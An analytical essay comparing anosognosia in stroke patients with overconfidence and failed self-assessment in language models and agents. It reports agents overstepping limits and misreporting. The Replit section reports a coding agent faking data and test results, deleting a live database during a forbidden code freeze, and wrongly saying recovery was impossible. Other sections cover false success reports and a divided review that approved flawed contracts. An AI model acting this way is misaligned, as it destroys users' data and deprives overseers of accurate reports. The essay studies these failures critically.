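In 2009, Fotopoulou and colleagues showed a patient with anosognosia for hemiplegia a video of the patient's own attempts to move. Kim, Park and Kim (2025), in *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke*, describe the result as a dramatic, immediate and permanent return of awareness.

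Besharati and colleagues repeated the method with two more patients in 2015. *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer's Disease* reports that the first session took place 15 days after the stroke for one patient and 89 days after it for the other, and that both regained awareness after seeing themselves. Kim and colleagues describe the patients' improvement as gradual, over repeated viewings, and more lasting than the brief effect of cold water in the ear. In 2024 Allum and colleagues used video during the rehabilitation of a fourth patient. The effect was again dramatic, but the unawareness later returned.

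Unaware patients can see their motionless arm at any time, and it rarely convinces them, so these results need explaining. Watching a video differs from glancing at the arm in at least three ways.

One is *timing*. A patient who looks at her arm while trying to lift it has just formed an intention to move. In Fotopoulou's false-hand experiment, that intention made patients discount what they saw. When the patient watches the same attempt later, she is no longer trying to move, so she has no new prediction that conflicts with what she sees.

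Another is *viewpoint*. On a screen she sees her body as she sees other people's, and she may judge it as some of Marcel's patients judged the examiner. Besharati notes that seeing the body from outside, in mirrors as well as videos, has sometimes restored awareness, either briefly or permanently.

The third is *neglect*, though it probably isn't the main reason. If the camera faces the patient, her left arm appears on the right of the screen, where she is more likely to notice it. But Beccherle and colleagues say that when an examiner moves the paralysed hand to the right and makes the patient attend to it, patients with anosognosia still deny the paralysis, whereas those who only neglect that side of the body may admit it.

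Researchers could easily test the effects of timing and viewpoint separately. Live video from a camera opposite the patient would change the viewpoint without adding a delay, and a replay from a camera on her forehead would add a delay without changing the viewpoint.

Researchers should also check whether the video has to show the patient. *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer's Disease* describes a study in which one group of people with psychosis watched themselves during an acute episode and another watched an actor playing somebody with acute psychosis. Both groups became more aware of their symptoms. If the same is true of hemiplegia, patients may benefit from seeing the condition clearly from outside, even in someone else.

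### How thin the evidence is

The three video studies of hemiplegia included four patients in total. Most patients recover from anosognosia for hemiplegia within weeks anyway, so the one tested after 15 days might have improved without a video. The one tested after 89 days is more informative, as is the immediate change in Fotopoulou's patient. But patients' answers fluctuate from one moment to the next, and doctors are less likely to publish a case in which the patient didn't change after seeing a video.

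The rest of the research on treatment is not much stronger. Kim and colleagues screened 1,559 records and kept nine studies, with 24 patients in all. None was a randomized trial. Eight of the patients came from Besharati's experiment with praise and criticism, which was not designed as a treatment.

A 2015 pilot study by Moro and colleagues came closest to confronting patients systematically with their errors. Four patients with long-standing strokes attempted actions, failed, and went over their errors, and their awareness improved. Repeated practice at analysing errors is different from a single demonstration by a doctor, so this result may be compatible with the many reports that showing patients their failures doesn't convince them. Marcel and colleagues found that some unaware patients didn't notice their failures when they happened, while others noticed them but soon forgot. A video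 might help the patients who don't notice, and repetition might help those who forget.

Kim and colleagues conclude that self-observation and error correction produce more lasting gains than treatments designed for neglect, such as prism glasses that shift what a patient sees. They may be right. In one patient, prisms improved the neglect but left the anosognosia unchanged. But each treatment was studied in only a handful of patients, so comparing them can only suggest what to test next.

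### Showing a model its own output

Izawa and colleagues cite the video studies as their reason for showing a model a transcript of its own answer, the text counterpart of a video. Seeing the transcript did not consistently help the model tell whether it was quantized.

The failure is easier to understand given how little evidence the transcript contained. A video of a paralysed patient shows decisively that the arm doesn't move, but a single answer from a quantized model contains almost no trace of the quantization. Izawa and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cai and colleagues in which even separate language models, trained as classifiers to detect quantization, did little better than guessing.

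We can therefore learn little from the quantization experiment about failures that leave evidence in the text. If a model claims to have run tests and the log contains no test command, the model could correct the claim by rereading the log, but the experiment can't show whether it would.

In both cases an outside check is simpler. The file that stores a model's weights normally records their precision, and running a benchmark shows whether compression has hurt the model's performance. A short program can search a log for the test command and compare the result with the model's report. Neither check depends on the model's ability to assess itself, though the second works only if the log is complete.

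### The same mistake in somebody else's name

Marcel's patients judged the examiner more accurately than they judged themselves. The corresponding remedy for a model is to present its answer as somebody else's and ask for corrections. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tests for what it calls the *self-correction blind spot*, a model's failure to correct an error in its own output when it can correct the same error in text from another source.

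To measure whether a model corrects its own errors less often than a user's, a researcher can place the same wrong calculation step in either the model's reply or the user's message. Suppose a model corrects 80 of 100 such errors in the user's messages but only 30 of them in its own replies. Because the errors are identical, the model's ability to recognize them can't account for the gap of 50.

A gap like this could have causes other than a model's leniency towards itself. A model continues the text it is given, and a reply that has begun one way is more likely to continue that way. Post-training may also contribute, because users often ask a model to find mistakes in their work, whereas most of the replies it learns to imitate don't contain a mistake followed by a correction.

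The researcher could test this by putting another model's text in the reply and the model's own text in the user's message. If the model still overlooked errors in the reply, regardless of who wrote them, the blind spot would depend on where the text appeared in the conversation. The comparison with patients would then be loose, because patients' answers depend on whom the question is about.

Presenting an answer as somebody else's can also make a model too critical. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, telling a model to answer as a layman lowered its confidence without changing its accuracy. Attributing an answer to someone else could have a similar effect, leading the model to find more errors but also to change more answers that were right. A study has to report both rates, for the same reason that Besharati's patients should have rated their healthy hand.

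Third-person questions are less useful when an answer can be tested. Code, for example, gives the same test results whoever wrote it. The questions are more useful for work such as essays and legal arguments, which no program can reliably mark.

### A record of successes and failures

In Barkan's contract experiment, a record of earlier results made several models more selective but left all of them overconfident.

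A program could make better use of the same record. Suppose a coding model has solved 12 of the 40 database tasks it attempted and 45 of the 50 formatting tasks. The program can ignore the model's own estimates and predict a 30% chance of success on the next database task and a 90% chance on the next formatting task. It can also keep the record between conversations, which the model alone can't do.

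These predictions don't distinguish between tasks in the same category. If the model reliably solves short database tasks and fails long ones, a prediction of 30% is wrong for both. If the model has some ability to tell them apart, combining its estimate with the record may work better than using either alone. A finished task with a reliable test doesn't need a prediction, because running the test will show whether the work is correct.

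### A separate admission of faults

In OpenAI's confessions method, published in December 2025, the model writes a separate report on its answer. Training rewards that report only for honesty, so the model is not penalized for honestly admitting a fault. The salt-water injection also made it easier to say that something was wrong, but it worked at the moment of the question, whereas the reward works during training.

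In the hallucination test described earlier, the model confessed to 93% of its hallucinations. It also confessed in 11 of the 58 cases (about 19%) where it had not hallucinated. Because hallucinations were common in that test, about four in five confessions were correct.

The proportion would be much lower in a setting where hallucinations are rare. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 answers contain one and both rates stay the same. The model would confess to about 47 of the 50 and wrongly confess in about 180 of the other 950 (19%). Only 47 of 227 confessions, about one in five, would be correct. Both rates might change in practice, but the example shows that a high rate of admission doesn't make confessions reliable.

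Even so, a confession could be an easy way to decide what to check. In the example, a person who checked only the 227 answers with confessions would find 47 of the 50 hallucinations and skip more than three quarters of the work. If a claim can be checked against the log, such as whether a test ran, a program should check it in every answer, with or without a confession. Confessions are more valuable for faults that leave no clear record, such as guessing what the user wanted.

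### Do the gains carry over?

A remedy that works only on the cases used to teach it is of limited use, because a user can't know what the next failure will be.

The best evidence that a gain can carry over comes from the comparison task in Izawa and colleagues' study. They trained 16-bit models to judge answers from three versions of a model, using general questions, news summaries and requests for simple explanations. They then tested the trained models on stories, programming and school mathematics. The models could still usually pick out the 4-bit answer when shown one from each version. But the judge was an intact model comparing a damaged version's answers with better ones, which is closer to a caregiver's rating than to self-awareness.

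The adapters that taught models to report their own precision did not carry over in this way, since they failed on new quantization methods.

The other remedies have had weaker tests. Every contract in Barkan's experiment was a short Python task, so the results don't show whether a model that had become more cautious about code would also be more cautious about other subjects, such as law. The hallucination test for confessions doesn't show whether learning to confess to one kind of fault carries over to others. A direct test would train a model to confess to one kind, such as inventing references, and measure how often it then admits to another, such as claiming to have run a command it never ran.

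A patient who has learned from a video that he can't clap may still expect to climb the stairs. In interviews with patients, Marcel and colleagues found that unawareness of what paralysis prevents was more widespread and more persistent than unawareness of the paralysis itself.

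## Accidents, bad decisions and false assurances

A stroke patient who believes she can walk may get out of bed without calling a nurse. Kim and colleagues see a particular safety risk when a patient discovers a deficit only by trying to act. Discovering it by trying to clap does no harm, but if she tries to stand, she may fall.

Jenkinson and colleagues note that some patients accept that they are paralysed and still try to walk. A nurse who relied on an interview would not recognise that these patients are at risk.

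Unawareness also interferes with treatment. According to *Unawareness of deficit in acute stroke*, patients who don't know they need rehabilitation fail to comply with it and benefit less. *From evidence to action*, a set of Italian recommendations on treating neglect, links anosognosia to poor cooperation, slower recovery and smaller gains from therapy.

### How much of the harm comes from unawareness?

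In *Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke Rehabilitation* (2001), Maeir, Soroker and Katz examined 46 patients with hemiplegia about a month after their strokes, 29 with brain damage on the right side and 17 on the left. They interviewed the patients and had them choose between one-handed and two-handed tasks. Patients with anosognosia were less safe at discharge (p < 0.036) and needed help with daily activities at follow-up. Maeir and colleagues conclude that anosognosia is a significant risk for a poor outcome.

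But a large stroke can damage both awareness and movement, so unaware patients might do worse even if their unawareness did no harm. Imagine 100 patients with severe strokes, half of them unaware, and 100 with mild strokes, of whom 10 are unaware. If 60% of the severe group and 20% of the mild group need help at home, regardless of awareness, the totals are:

| | Severe strokes | Mild strokes | Need help at home |
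|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware patients | 50 | 10 | 32 of 60 (53%) |
| Aware patients | 50 | 90 | 48 of 140 (34%) |

Unawareness could look harmful here even if it made no difference. To rule this out, researchers have to compare patients whose strokes were about equally severe, which is hard with only 46 people. Maeir's patients were also a month past their strokes, when many people have already regained awareness, so those who were still unaware may have had worse strokes than the rest.

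According to *From evidence to action*, neglect, which often accompanies anosognosia, leads to more accidents, a higher risk of falls and longer stays in rehabilitation. *Visuospatial Neglect* cites research in which anosognosia predicted difficulties with daily activities after a stroke, but this doesn't show that anosognosia caused them.

Unawareness probably does some harm of its own, since a patient who refuses therapy or stands up alone is acting on a false belief. These results don't show how much of the poorer recovery is due to unawareness, and the evidence on falls is weaker than the evidence on rehabilitation.

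### From a wrong estimate to a bad decision

An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools. An overconfident agent can do damage when it takes on a task, carries on after an error, or reports the result.

Suppose a job earns $100 if an agent succeeds and costs $200 to repair if it fails. If the agent estimates its chance of success at 80%, it expects to gain 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = $40. If its real chance is 50%, it will lose 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 100 = $50 on average. The agent's error is in its estimate. Its decision follows sensibly from that estimate, as the decisions of Barkan and colleagues' models did from theirs.

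An agent can then repeat the same mistake at every step. If a repair fails and the agent still predicts success, it will try another, and some repairs can't be undone. A false report at the end makes the failure worse, because the user builds on something that doesn't work.

False reports of success can be measured as a share of an agent's failures or as a share of its claims of success, and the two rates are easy to confuse. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, completes 60, and claims success on those 60 and on 30 of the 40 it failed. It has misreported 75% of its failures, but a third of its claims of success (30 of 90) are false. The first rate measures how the agent behaves when it fails. The second matters more to a user who has just read "done", and it depends on how hard the tasks are. If the same agent completed 95 of the 100 tasks and still misreported 75% of its failures, only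 about 4% of its claims would be false.

### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, spent nine days building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He described what he wanted in ordinary language, and the agent wrote and ran the code.

The false reports began before the accident. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes a post in which Lemkin complained that the agent had spent the day covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. He also complained that it had lied about a unit test, an automatic check on a small piece of code.

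Then the agent deleted the live database during a *code freeze*, when Lemkin had forbidden any changes. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. The agent's database queries had come back empty, and it responded by running destructive commands. Lemkin had not realized that testing and real data shared the same database.

When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback function did not cover databases. He then found that the rollback did work, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

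This last error was the opposite of overclaiming, since the agent understated what was possible. It could still have done serious harm, because Lemkin might have believed it and given up on data that he could restore.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent had no access to the proper internal documentation. That would explain why it didn't know about the rollback, but not why it gave a definite answer instead of saying that it didn't know. On 1 August the company announced that the agent could now consult all of Replit's public documentation (Replit, *August 1, 2025*, 2025). This should help with questions that the documentation covers, but an agent that fills gaps with confident statements may still do so on other questions.

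SaaStr also says that the agent tried to conceal the deletion, but the published exchanges only weakly support this. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that when Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the whole database without permission, it said yes and listed what it had done. The false claims about the unit test are better candidates for deception, but they were lies only if the agent had registered the true result, and Lemkin's quoted posts don't show that it had.

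I would be just as cautious about the agent's explanation that it "panicked instead of thinking". SaaStr repeats the panic as part of the cause, but the only evidence for it is what the agent wrote when Lemkin asked for a reason. People often explain their accidents this way, so a language model is likely to write the phrase whether or not anything like panic occurred. I would trust it about as much as a patient's claim that a paralysed arm is only sprained.

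Most of what is publicly known comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, but Masad confirmed the central fact, that the agent had deleted data from the live database. One case can't show how often such things happen, but it shows that a wrong statement about what is possible can matter as much as the original mistake.

### Sixteen contradictions

A report can also give false assurance when nobody has lied and no command has failed. Fukui planted four contradictions in each of four long documents: a fund prospectus, a software agreement and two technical specifications. Each contradiction was between two sections that were far apart and looked fine on their own. In the software agreement, for example, one clause sent all disputes to arbitration in Singapore, while another sent disputes about termination to a court in Tokyo.

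In one condition a single copy of a model reviewed the whole document. In the other, five copies each reviewed some of the sections, without being told that the document had been divided, and the system combined their work into one report. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, received the answer key and judged whether the report had identified each contradiction. Fukui also ran clean versions of the documents to count false alarms. These are the results for five of the ten configurations:

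| | Missed by one copy | Missed when divided | False alarms when divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.6% | 94.4% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with reasoning | 23.1% | 73.8% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 98.8% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.6% | 98.1% | 0% |
| Grok-4 | 21.2% | 100% | 0% |

Nine of the ten configurations found most of the contradictions when working alone, but each lost at least two thirds of that ability when the document was divided. The tenth, Llama 3.3 70B, missed nearly all of the contradictions in both conditions.

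Before submitting the paper, Fukui discovered that the software had assigned sections using labels from an earlier project that didn't match these documents. He corrected the assignments for two of the documents and repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.7 without reasoning. One copy found 70 of 80 contradictions (87.5%), and the divided system found 12 of 80 (15%). The loss was about as large as before, so the wrong labels had not caused it.

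The divided system found 25% of the contradictions in the second document, compared with 5% in the prospectus. The difference is a little puzzling. Fukui suggests that one copy may sometimes have held both halves of a contradiction, although he says he had checked that the halves went to different copies. Whatever the reason, the divided system had still lost most of its ability to find contradictions.

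This loss is mainly a lack of evidence. A copy that has seen only the arbitration clause can't know that the clause conflicts with another, just as a patient can't discover that her arm is motionless if she never looks at it or feels it. The harm comes from combining five partial reviews into a report that reads as if somebody had checked the whole contract.

A user can learn very little from such a report when it mentions no contradiction. With the original assignments, Claude Opus 4.7 without reasoning failed to report 86.2% of the real contradictions and raised no false alarm in 93.8% of the checks on clean documents. If the probability of a contradiction was 50% beforehand, a report that doesn't mention one lowers it only to 86.2 / (86.2 + 93.8) ≈ 48%.

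### Seen but not reported

In some runs, missing evidence doesn't seem to fully explain the failure. During each review, Fukui asked every copy for private notes at two fixed points. In one run on the software agreement, Opus 4.7 wrote that the contract looked mutual but actually favoured one party, and that this was visible only when several sections were compared. At least one copy had therefore presumably learned about more than its own share of the document. Yet the final report mentioned none of the four contradictions and approved the finished work.

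A run with Grok-4 went differently. The model had found two of the four contradictions when working alone, but none came up in the divided version, where the closing discussion was mostly about an absent colleague.

Fukui calls the first kind of run anosodiaphoria rather than anosognosia because he thinks the model recognized a fault in its notes, then treated it with indifference in its report. He also distinguishes this from flattery, because the model was not talking to a user who wanted to hear that the contract was sound.

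The notes are weaker evidence of recognition than he suggests. A contract can favour one side in every clause without contradicting itself. The passages he quotes describe unfairness, but they don't mention that two clauses send the same dispute to different places, which is what the report was supposed to identify. So the model may have noticed the unfairness and missed the contradiction, in which case it couldn't have been indifferent to the contradiction.

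It is also unclear how often this happens. Fukui tried to count false assurances with an automated judge, but across three versions of its instructions, only about 17% to 50% of the cases it flagged were correct. Searching for phrases such as "no issues" did no better, because models also used them about matters that were in order. He therefore gives no rate, but has published all the runs in which the report missed every contradiction so that readers can check his examples.

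The paper has a single author, and part of its analysis was post hoc. Newer Anthropic models tended to miss fewer contradictions and raise more false alarms. Fukui thinks stronger alignment training lowered their threshold for raising an alarm. That may be right, but newer models also differ from older ones in many other ways, and two of his five "generations" are the same model with reasoning switched off and on. The automated judge read only the first 8,000 characters of each report, so it could have missed a contradiction mentioned near the end of a longer one. None of this undermines the main finding, which is very large and doesn't depend on a theory about training.

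### When awareness can't be restored

If a patient still believes she can walk, the staff have to keep her safe even though she doesn't agree that she is in danger. Somebody can be with her whenever she stands, an alarm can alert the ward when she leaves her bed, and her family can block the stairs at home. A sign that says "call before getting up" is less useful, because it works only if she thinks it applies to her. Supervision also gives her less privacy and less practice at moving, so it makes sense to restrict only the dangerous actions.

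Lemkin's code freeze was like the sign. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, and the agent kept changing the code. Replit's main response was to add a barrier. It began separating the test database from the live one and, by default, restricting the agent to the test copy. An agent restricted this way can't delete the live data, even if it is wrong about what it is doing.

The company also promised a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but change nothing. SaaStr doubts that this is a true code freeze. It recommends that a person approve any destructive action, that the system log every step, and that companies test their backups without relying on what the agent says about them. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that the same things would have happened again, but that he would have challenged what the agent told him.

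The corresponding precaution for a long contract is to have at least one reviewer read all of it. Fukui points out that a full record of which copy did what wouldn't be enough, since it can't reveal a conflict that no copy could have seen. Even the single copy in his repeated test missed one contradiction in eight, so a lawyer should also read any contract that matters.

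## Where the comparison between patients and models breaks down

A patient who stands up without calling a nurse and a coding agent that deletes a live database both act on a mistake about what is safe. This similarity is too loose to give researchers anything to test, since it also applies to a driver who trusts a fuel gauge stuck on full.

The comparison with anosognosia is useful only if it leads researchers to expect a result that a simpler account would not. On the simpler account, a model's stated confidence is too high because training rewarded confident answers and taught the model little about its own success rate. This account already predicts overclaiming, so another example of overclaiming can't support the clinical comparison. A model that, given the same evidence, recognized another model's failures but missed its own would support the comparison much better.

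Izawa and colleagues tested a prediction taken from the clinic by showing models their own answers, as doctors had shown patients videos. The prediction was at least falsifiable, and it failed, though the test was weak.

### Did models ever have a monitor?

Izawa and colleagues point out that anosognosia comes from damage to monitoring circuits that used to work, whereas language models "likely never developed them". Before her stroke, a patient could tell whether her arm had moved. Cold water in the ear can briefly restore a patient's awareness, but no remedy can restore monitoring in a model that never had it.

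GPT-4 is a possible counterexample, because it had useful calibration and lost some of it in post-training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites work from 2022 in which models judged fairly accurately which multiple-choice questions they could answer. It also reports that post-training with human feedback made GPT-4's answer probabilities less well calibrated, possibly because the reward system favoured confident responses.

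But a model can be well calibrated without a monitor that checks its answers. Suppose a model gives option B a 70% probability on each of a hundred questions. Training on next-token prediction penalizes probabilities that don't match how often each token occurs, so B should be right about 70 times. GPT-4 lost well-calibrated probabilities, which is a smaller loss than losing the ability to compare an attempt with its result.

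Developers can try to build the missing ability. Yax, Palminteri and colleagues (*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, 2026) trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. On questions similar to the training data, the predictions tracked the models' real accuracy. In other subjects, they tracked how consistent the answers were. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in 19 of 20 attempts, a prediction based on consistency will be high even though the answer is wrong. Yax and colleagues conclude that such training may not teach models to detect their confident errors, which most resemble a patient's.

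### Unaware of one deficit but not another

Anosognosia can be selective. Bottini and colleagues describe patients who know that they have lost feeling in a limb but not that it is paralysed. A few others accept that they can't move an arm but deny that it belongs to them.

Some of these dissociations run in both directions. In the study of 57 patients that Gainotti reviews, ten were unaware only of their neglect and two only of their weakness. If neglect were simply harder to notice than paralysis, that would explain the ten, but the two should have been unaware of their neglect as well. Two patients are not many, and an examiner could have misjudged either. However, Bottini and colleagues cite several other studies with similar results, and they take the pattern as evidence for separate monitoring systems. They also mention a rival Bayesian theory, in which a single kind of process could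 produce the same variety.

The patients are aware of one deficit and unaware of another. Izawa and colleagues see a parallel in their trained models, which could report their precision but not whether they were quantized. The parallel is poor because both questions concern a single property, and the models answered them inconsistently.

A model that overclaims in one subject may also do so in others. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could solve questions from six benchmarks. Models that said yes unusually often in one condition tended to do so in others, with a median correlation of about 0.5, which suggests that the tendency is partly general. But the comparison covers five conditions from only two benchmarks, one in mathematics and one in general knowledge, and four of the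 ten correlations are between conditions of the same benchmark.

Other results look more specific. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) measured how much four models' confidence revealed about whether their answers to trivia questions were right. Gemma-2's score ranged from 0.079 in its worst subject to 0.275 in its best. But all four models scored worst in science and technology, which suggests that the cause was something about those questions rather than a separate blind spot in each model. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) found that none of 20 models was best on all six of its tests, but several models scored so closely that this is unsurprising. A survey, *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), treats the question as open, with early evidence for specificity.

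These findings can all be true, because a general readiness to say yes is compatible with confidence that is more informative in some subjects than in others. None of them matches the dissociations in patients. A matching result would look like this imaginary one:

| | Maths: solved | Maths: predicted | Law: solved | Law: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 42% | 40% | 85% |
| Model B | 40% | 85% | 40% | 42% |

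Equal success rates are essential for comparing awareness of errors. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports an overconfidence rate for GPT-4o of 18% in Mandarin and 11% in English, based on wrong answers given in confident language. The rate may be higher in Mandarin because the model is less aware of its errors or just because it makes more of them.

Even the result in the table could have an ordinary cause, such as developers penalizing wrong answers more heavily in maths for Model A and in law for Model B. Researchers would have to rule that out before comparing either model with a patient.

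### Whose ability is the model judging?

Some of Marcel's patients overrated themselves but correctly judged that the examiner would struggle with the same impairment, so their error was specific to themselves. Moran and Whiting's results suggest that a model's claim that it can solve a problem is often closer to a claim about what language models in general can solve.

Researchers looked at questions where one model predicted that it would succeed and another predicted that it would fail. If the models' confidence reflected their own strengths, the more confident one should usually have done better. On the general-knowledge questions, the average correlation between the difference in confidence and the difference in performance was only 0.037, and it disappeared among models of similar overall ability. The average prediction of all the models also predicted GPT-4o's successes in mathematics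 better than GPT-4o did when asked 20 times (an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.63).

In mathematics, differences in confidence predicted which model would do better, but only when Moran and Whiting compared models trained to reason with models that had no such training. The reasoning models were often solving the problem before saying whether they could, so mathematics is not a clear exception to the lack of self-knowledge.

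A yes-or-no answer is a crude measure, and Ackerman did find modest signs of self-knowledge using games. But if a model is mostly judging how hard a question looks, a wrong prediction is a mistake about the question, which "unawareness of one's own deficit" describes poorly.

### Lasting beliefs and changing answers

A patient may believe for weeks that her paralyzed arm works, and may feel it move. But a model can give different answers to the same question in two conversations, because the software usually picks each token partly at random.

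In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comşa and Shanahan (2025) used sampling temperature to argue that a model could introspect in a modest sense. They had a model write a short sentence about elephants and say whether its temperature was high or low. Under their "lightweight" definition, a correct answer counts as introspection if the temperature setting helped cause it, even if the model has no direct access to its own states.

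Song and colleagues repeated the test in June 2025 with two GPT and two Gemini models. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature when asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting was. They were also no better at judging their own sentences than other models' sentences.

The philosopher Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, rejects the lightweight account itself. She gives three arguments and considers each sufficient on its own:

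- **Nobody is there to introspect.** Introspection takes time, so it requires a subject who persists through it. Memories, beliefs and desires connect the stages of a person's life, whereas a model rereads a record of the conversation at each step. Zakharova compares its self-reports to a fictional character's diary, which can sound introspective although the character doesn't exist.
- **The model could have the wrong system in mind.** A woman who feels hungry may be mistaken about the feeling, but she can't sensibly wonder whether the hungry person is somebody else. A model that infers its temperature from a sentence has no such guarantee, since another system could have written the sentence.
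- **Self-monitoring is too common.** A smart heating system measures the temperature in each room, adjusts itself and sends reports to its owner's phone, but it doesn't introspect.

Zakharova suggests testing whether models judge their own text better than other models' text. Song ran this test, and the result supports Zakharova's second argument.

Defenders of the lightweight account can answer the third by pointing out that a heating system has no mental states to monitor. The philosophers Kammerer and Frankish, for example, define introspection as representing one's current *mental* states in a way that can guide behaviour. Zakharova replies that their definition doesn't require the system to represent those states as mental, so the monitoring mechanism could be the same in both cases.

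Knowing what one can do is different from introspecting, so this dispute matters less to the comparison. A patient can learn from looking at her arm, or from her doctor, that it is paralysed, and anyone else could use the same evidence. A model could likewise judge its abilities well or badly without introspecting in Zakharova's sense.

Her point about persistence weakens the comparison more, because the striking feature of anosognosia is that the patient's belief survives correction. A model carries no belief, corrected or not, from one ordinary conversation to the next. Its weights do preserve a tendency to answer in a certain way, which researchers can measure by asking the same question in 20 new conversations. They can't do that with a patient, who may remember the question.

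### No healthy state to compare with

A neurologist calls a patient unaware because people can normally tell whether they can lift an arm, and because this patient could tell before the stroke. The right comparison for a model is much less clear. Izawa and colleagues used the unquantized originals as the healthy versions, but these couldn't reliably report their own state either. They suggest training a model to memorize a reference pattern from its unquantized state so that it can report departures from that pattern, but this would create a normal state where none existed.

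Psychologists also have a measure that doesn't depend on a healthy comparison group. The quantity *d′* measures how well a person does a task, such as telling true statements from false ones. *Meta-d′* is the d′ that their confidence ratings would imply if they made full use of the evidence behind the person's answers. If someone has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.5, so their confidence reflects only part of that evidence.

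Researchers now apply this ratio to language models. It is more useful than the AUROC for comparing models of different ability, because the AUROC partly reflects how good a model is at the task. But like the AUROC, it measures discrimination, not calibration, so researchers can't use it to establish how much overclaiming is normal.

### Experiments that patients don't allow

Stimulating a patient's brain affects a whole region at once. With a model, researchers can make an exact copy, change one component, run it on the same text and restore the original afterwards.

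A researcher could search for the dissociations described above much more cleanly in a model by disabling small parts of it one at a time. One such change might make the model overclaim in mathematics without affecting its mathematical ability or its judgments of its own ability in law. If another change did the reverse, the model would have partly separate mechanisms for judging its ability in the two subjects. Strokes rarely provide such clear evidence because they damage whatever tissue the blocked artery supplied.

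Retraining is less targeted. When Izawa and colleagues trained models to report their precision, the models also began to answer ordinary questions too briefly and did slightly worse on benchmarks. Even an experiment without such side effects wouldn't show how a stroke causes unawareness unless there were evidence that brains and models use similar mechanisms.

### The trouble with clinical words

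The word "anosognosia" suggests that a person has lost an ability through injury. Most models that overclaim have suffered no damage, and even many of the quantized ones had no measurable deficit to be unaware of, so the title *Anosognosia in LLMs* could easily mislead someone who read nothing else. The word may also suggest the wrong remedy, such as improving the model's insight when a short program could check the log.

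The usual reply is that the comparison concerns only function. Izawa and colleagues call theirs a functional analogy, and one can compare how two systems detect and report errors without claiming that either has experiences. People also adapt to borrowed words, and hardly anyone thinks that a computer with "memory" remembers its past as a person does.

This reply addresses the worry about experience but not the one about damage. Whether a system has lost a working monitor is also a question about function, and most models don't seem to have lost one. The clinical term is fine for explaining where a hypothesis came from, but "it reported a test that it had not run" describes a model's behaviour more clearly and assumes less.

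### Two plainer comparisons

Most overclaiming by models is closer to ordinary human overconfidence than to anosognosia, because ordinary overconfidence comes in degrees and doesn't require an injury. Moran and Whiting mention the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who do badly at a task tend to overestimate themselves. If models were similar, weaker ones should overclaim more. In tests, Barkan found this trend within the Claude family but not across the Llama and GPT models.

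Even if weaker models overestimated themselves more, we could infer little about their insight from that. A model that always predicts 80% success overestimates itself by 60 points if it solves 20% of the tasks, and by only 10 points if it solves 70%.

The other comparison is with a forecaster whose employer scores her badly. Suppose he counts only how often she correctly says "rain" or "dry". On a day with a 60% chance of rain she should say "rain", and she gains nothing by admitting her doubt. He could instead use the *Brier score*, which penalizes the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry). If the real chance is p and she states q, her expected penalty is

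p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is lowest when q = p. With a 60% chance of rain, stating 60% costs her 0.24 on average and stating 100% costs 0.40.

Moran and Whiting see a similar incentive in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. They think a model's readiness to say yes may be a general policy that different rewards could change.

Several predictions of the forecaster comparison fit the evidence reasonably well. Models should overclaim across subjects that developers score in the same way, and changing the scoring should change this behaviour, as it did when Mohamadi and colleagues penalized wrong answers in training. Practice should also help most with familiar kinds of judgment. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more consistent gains on new medical and legal questions when training combined rating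 confidence in a single answer with comparing confidence between two questions.

Bad scoring explains exaggerated probabilities better than it explains invented events. It gives a forecaster a reason to sound sure of rain, but not to describe a weather balloon she never launched. The model that claimed to have run code on a laptop is more like the patient who says "there, it's done", although the model could have been imitating programmers' posts, which would explain the claim without a comparison to neurology.
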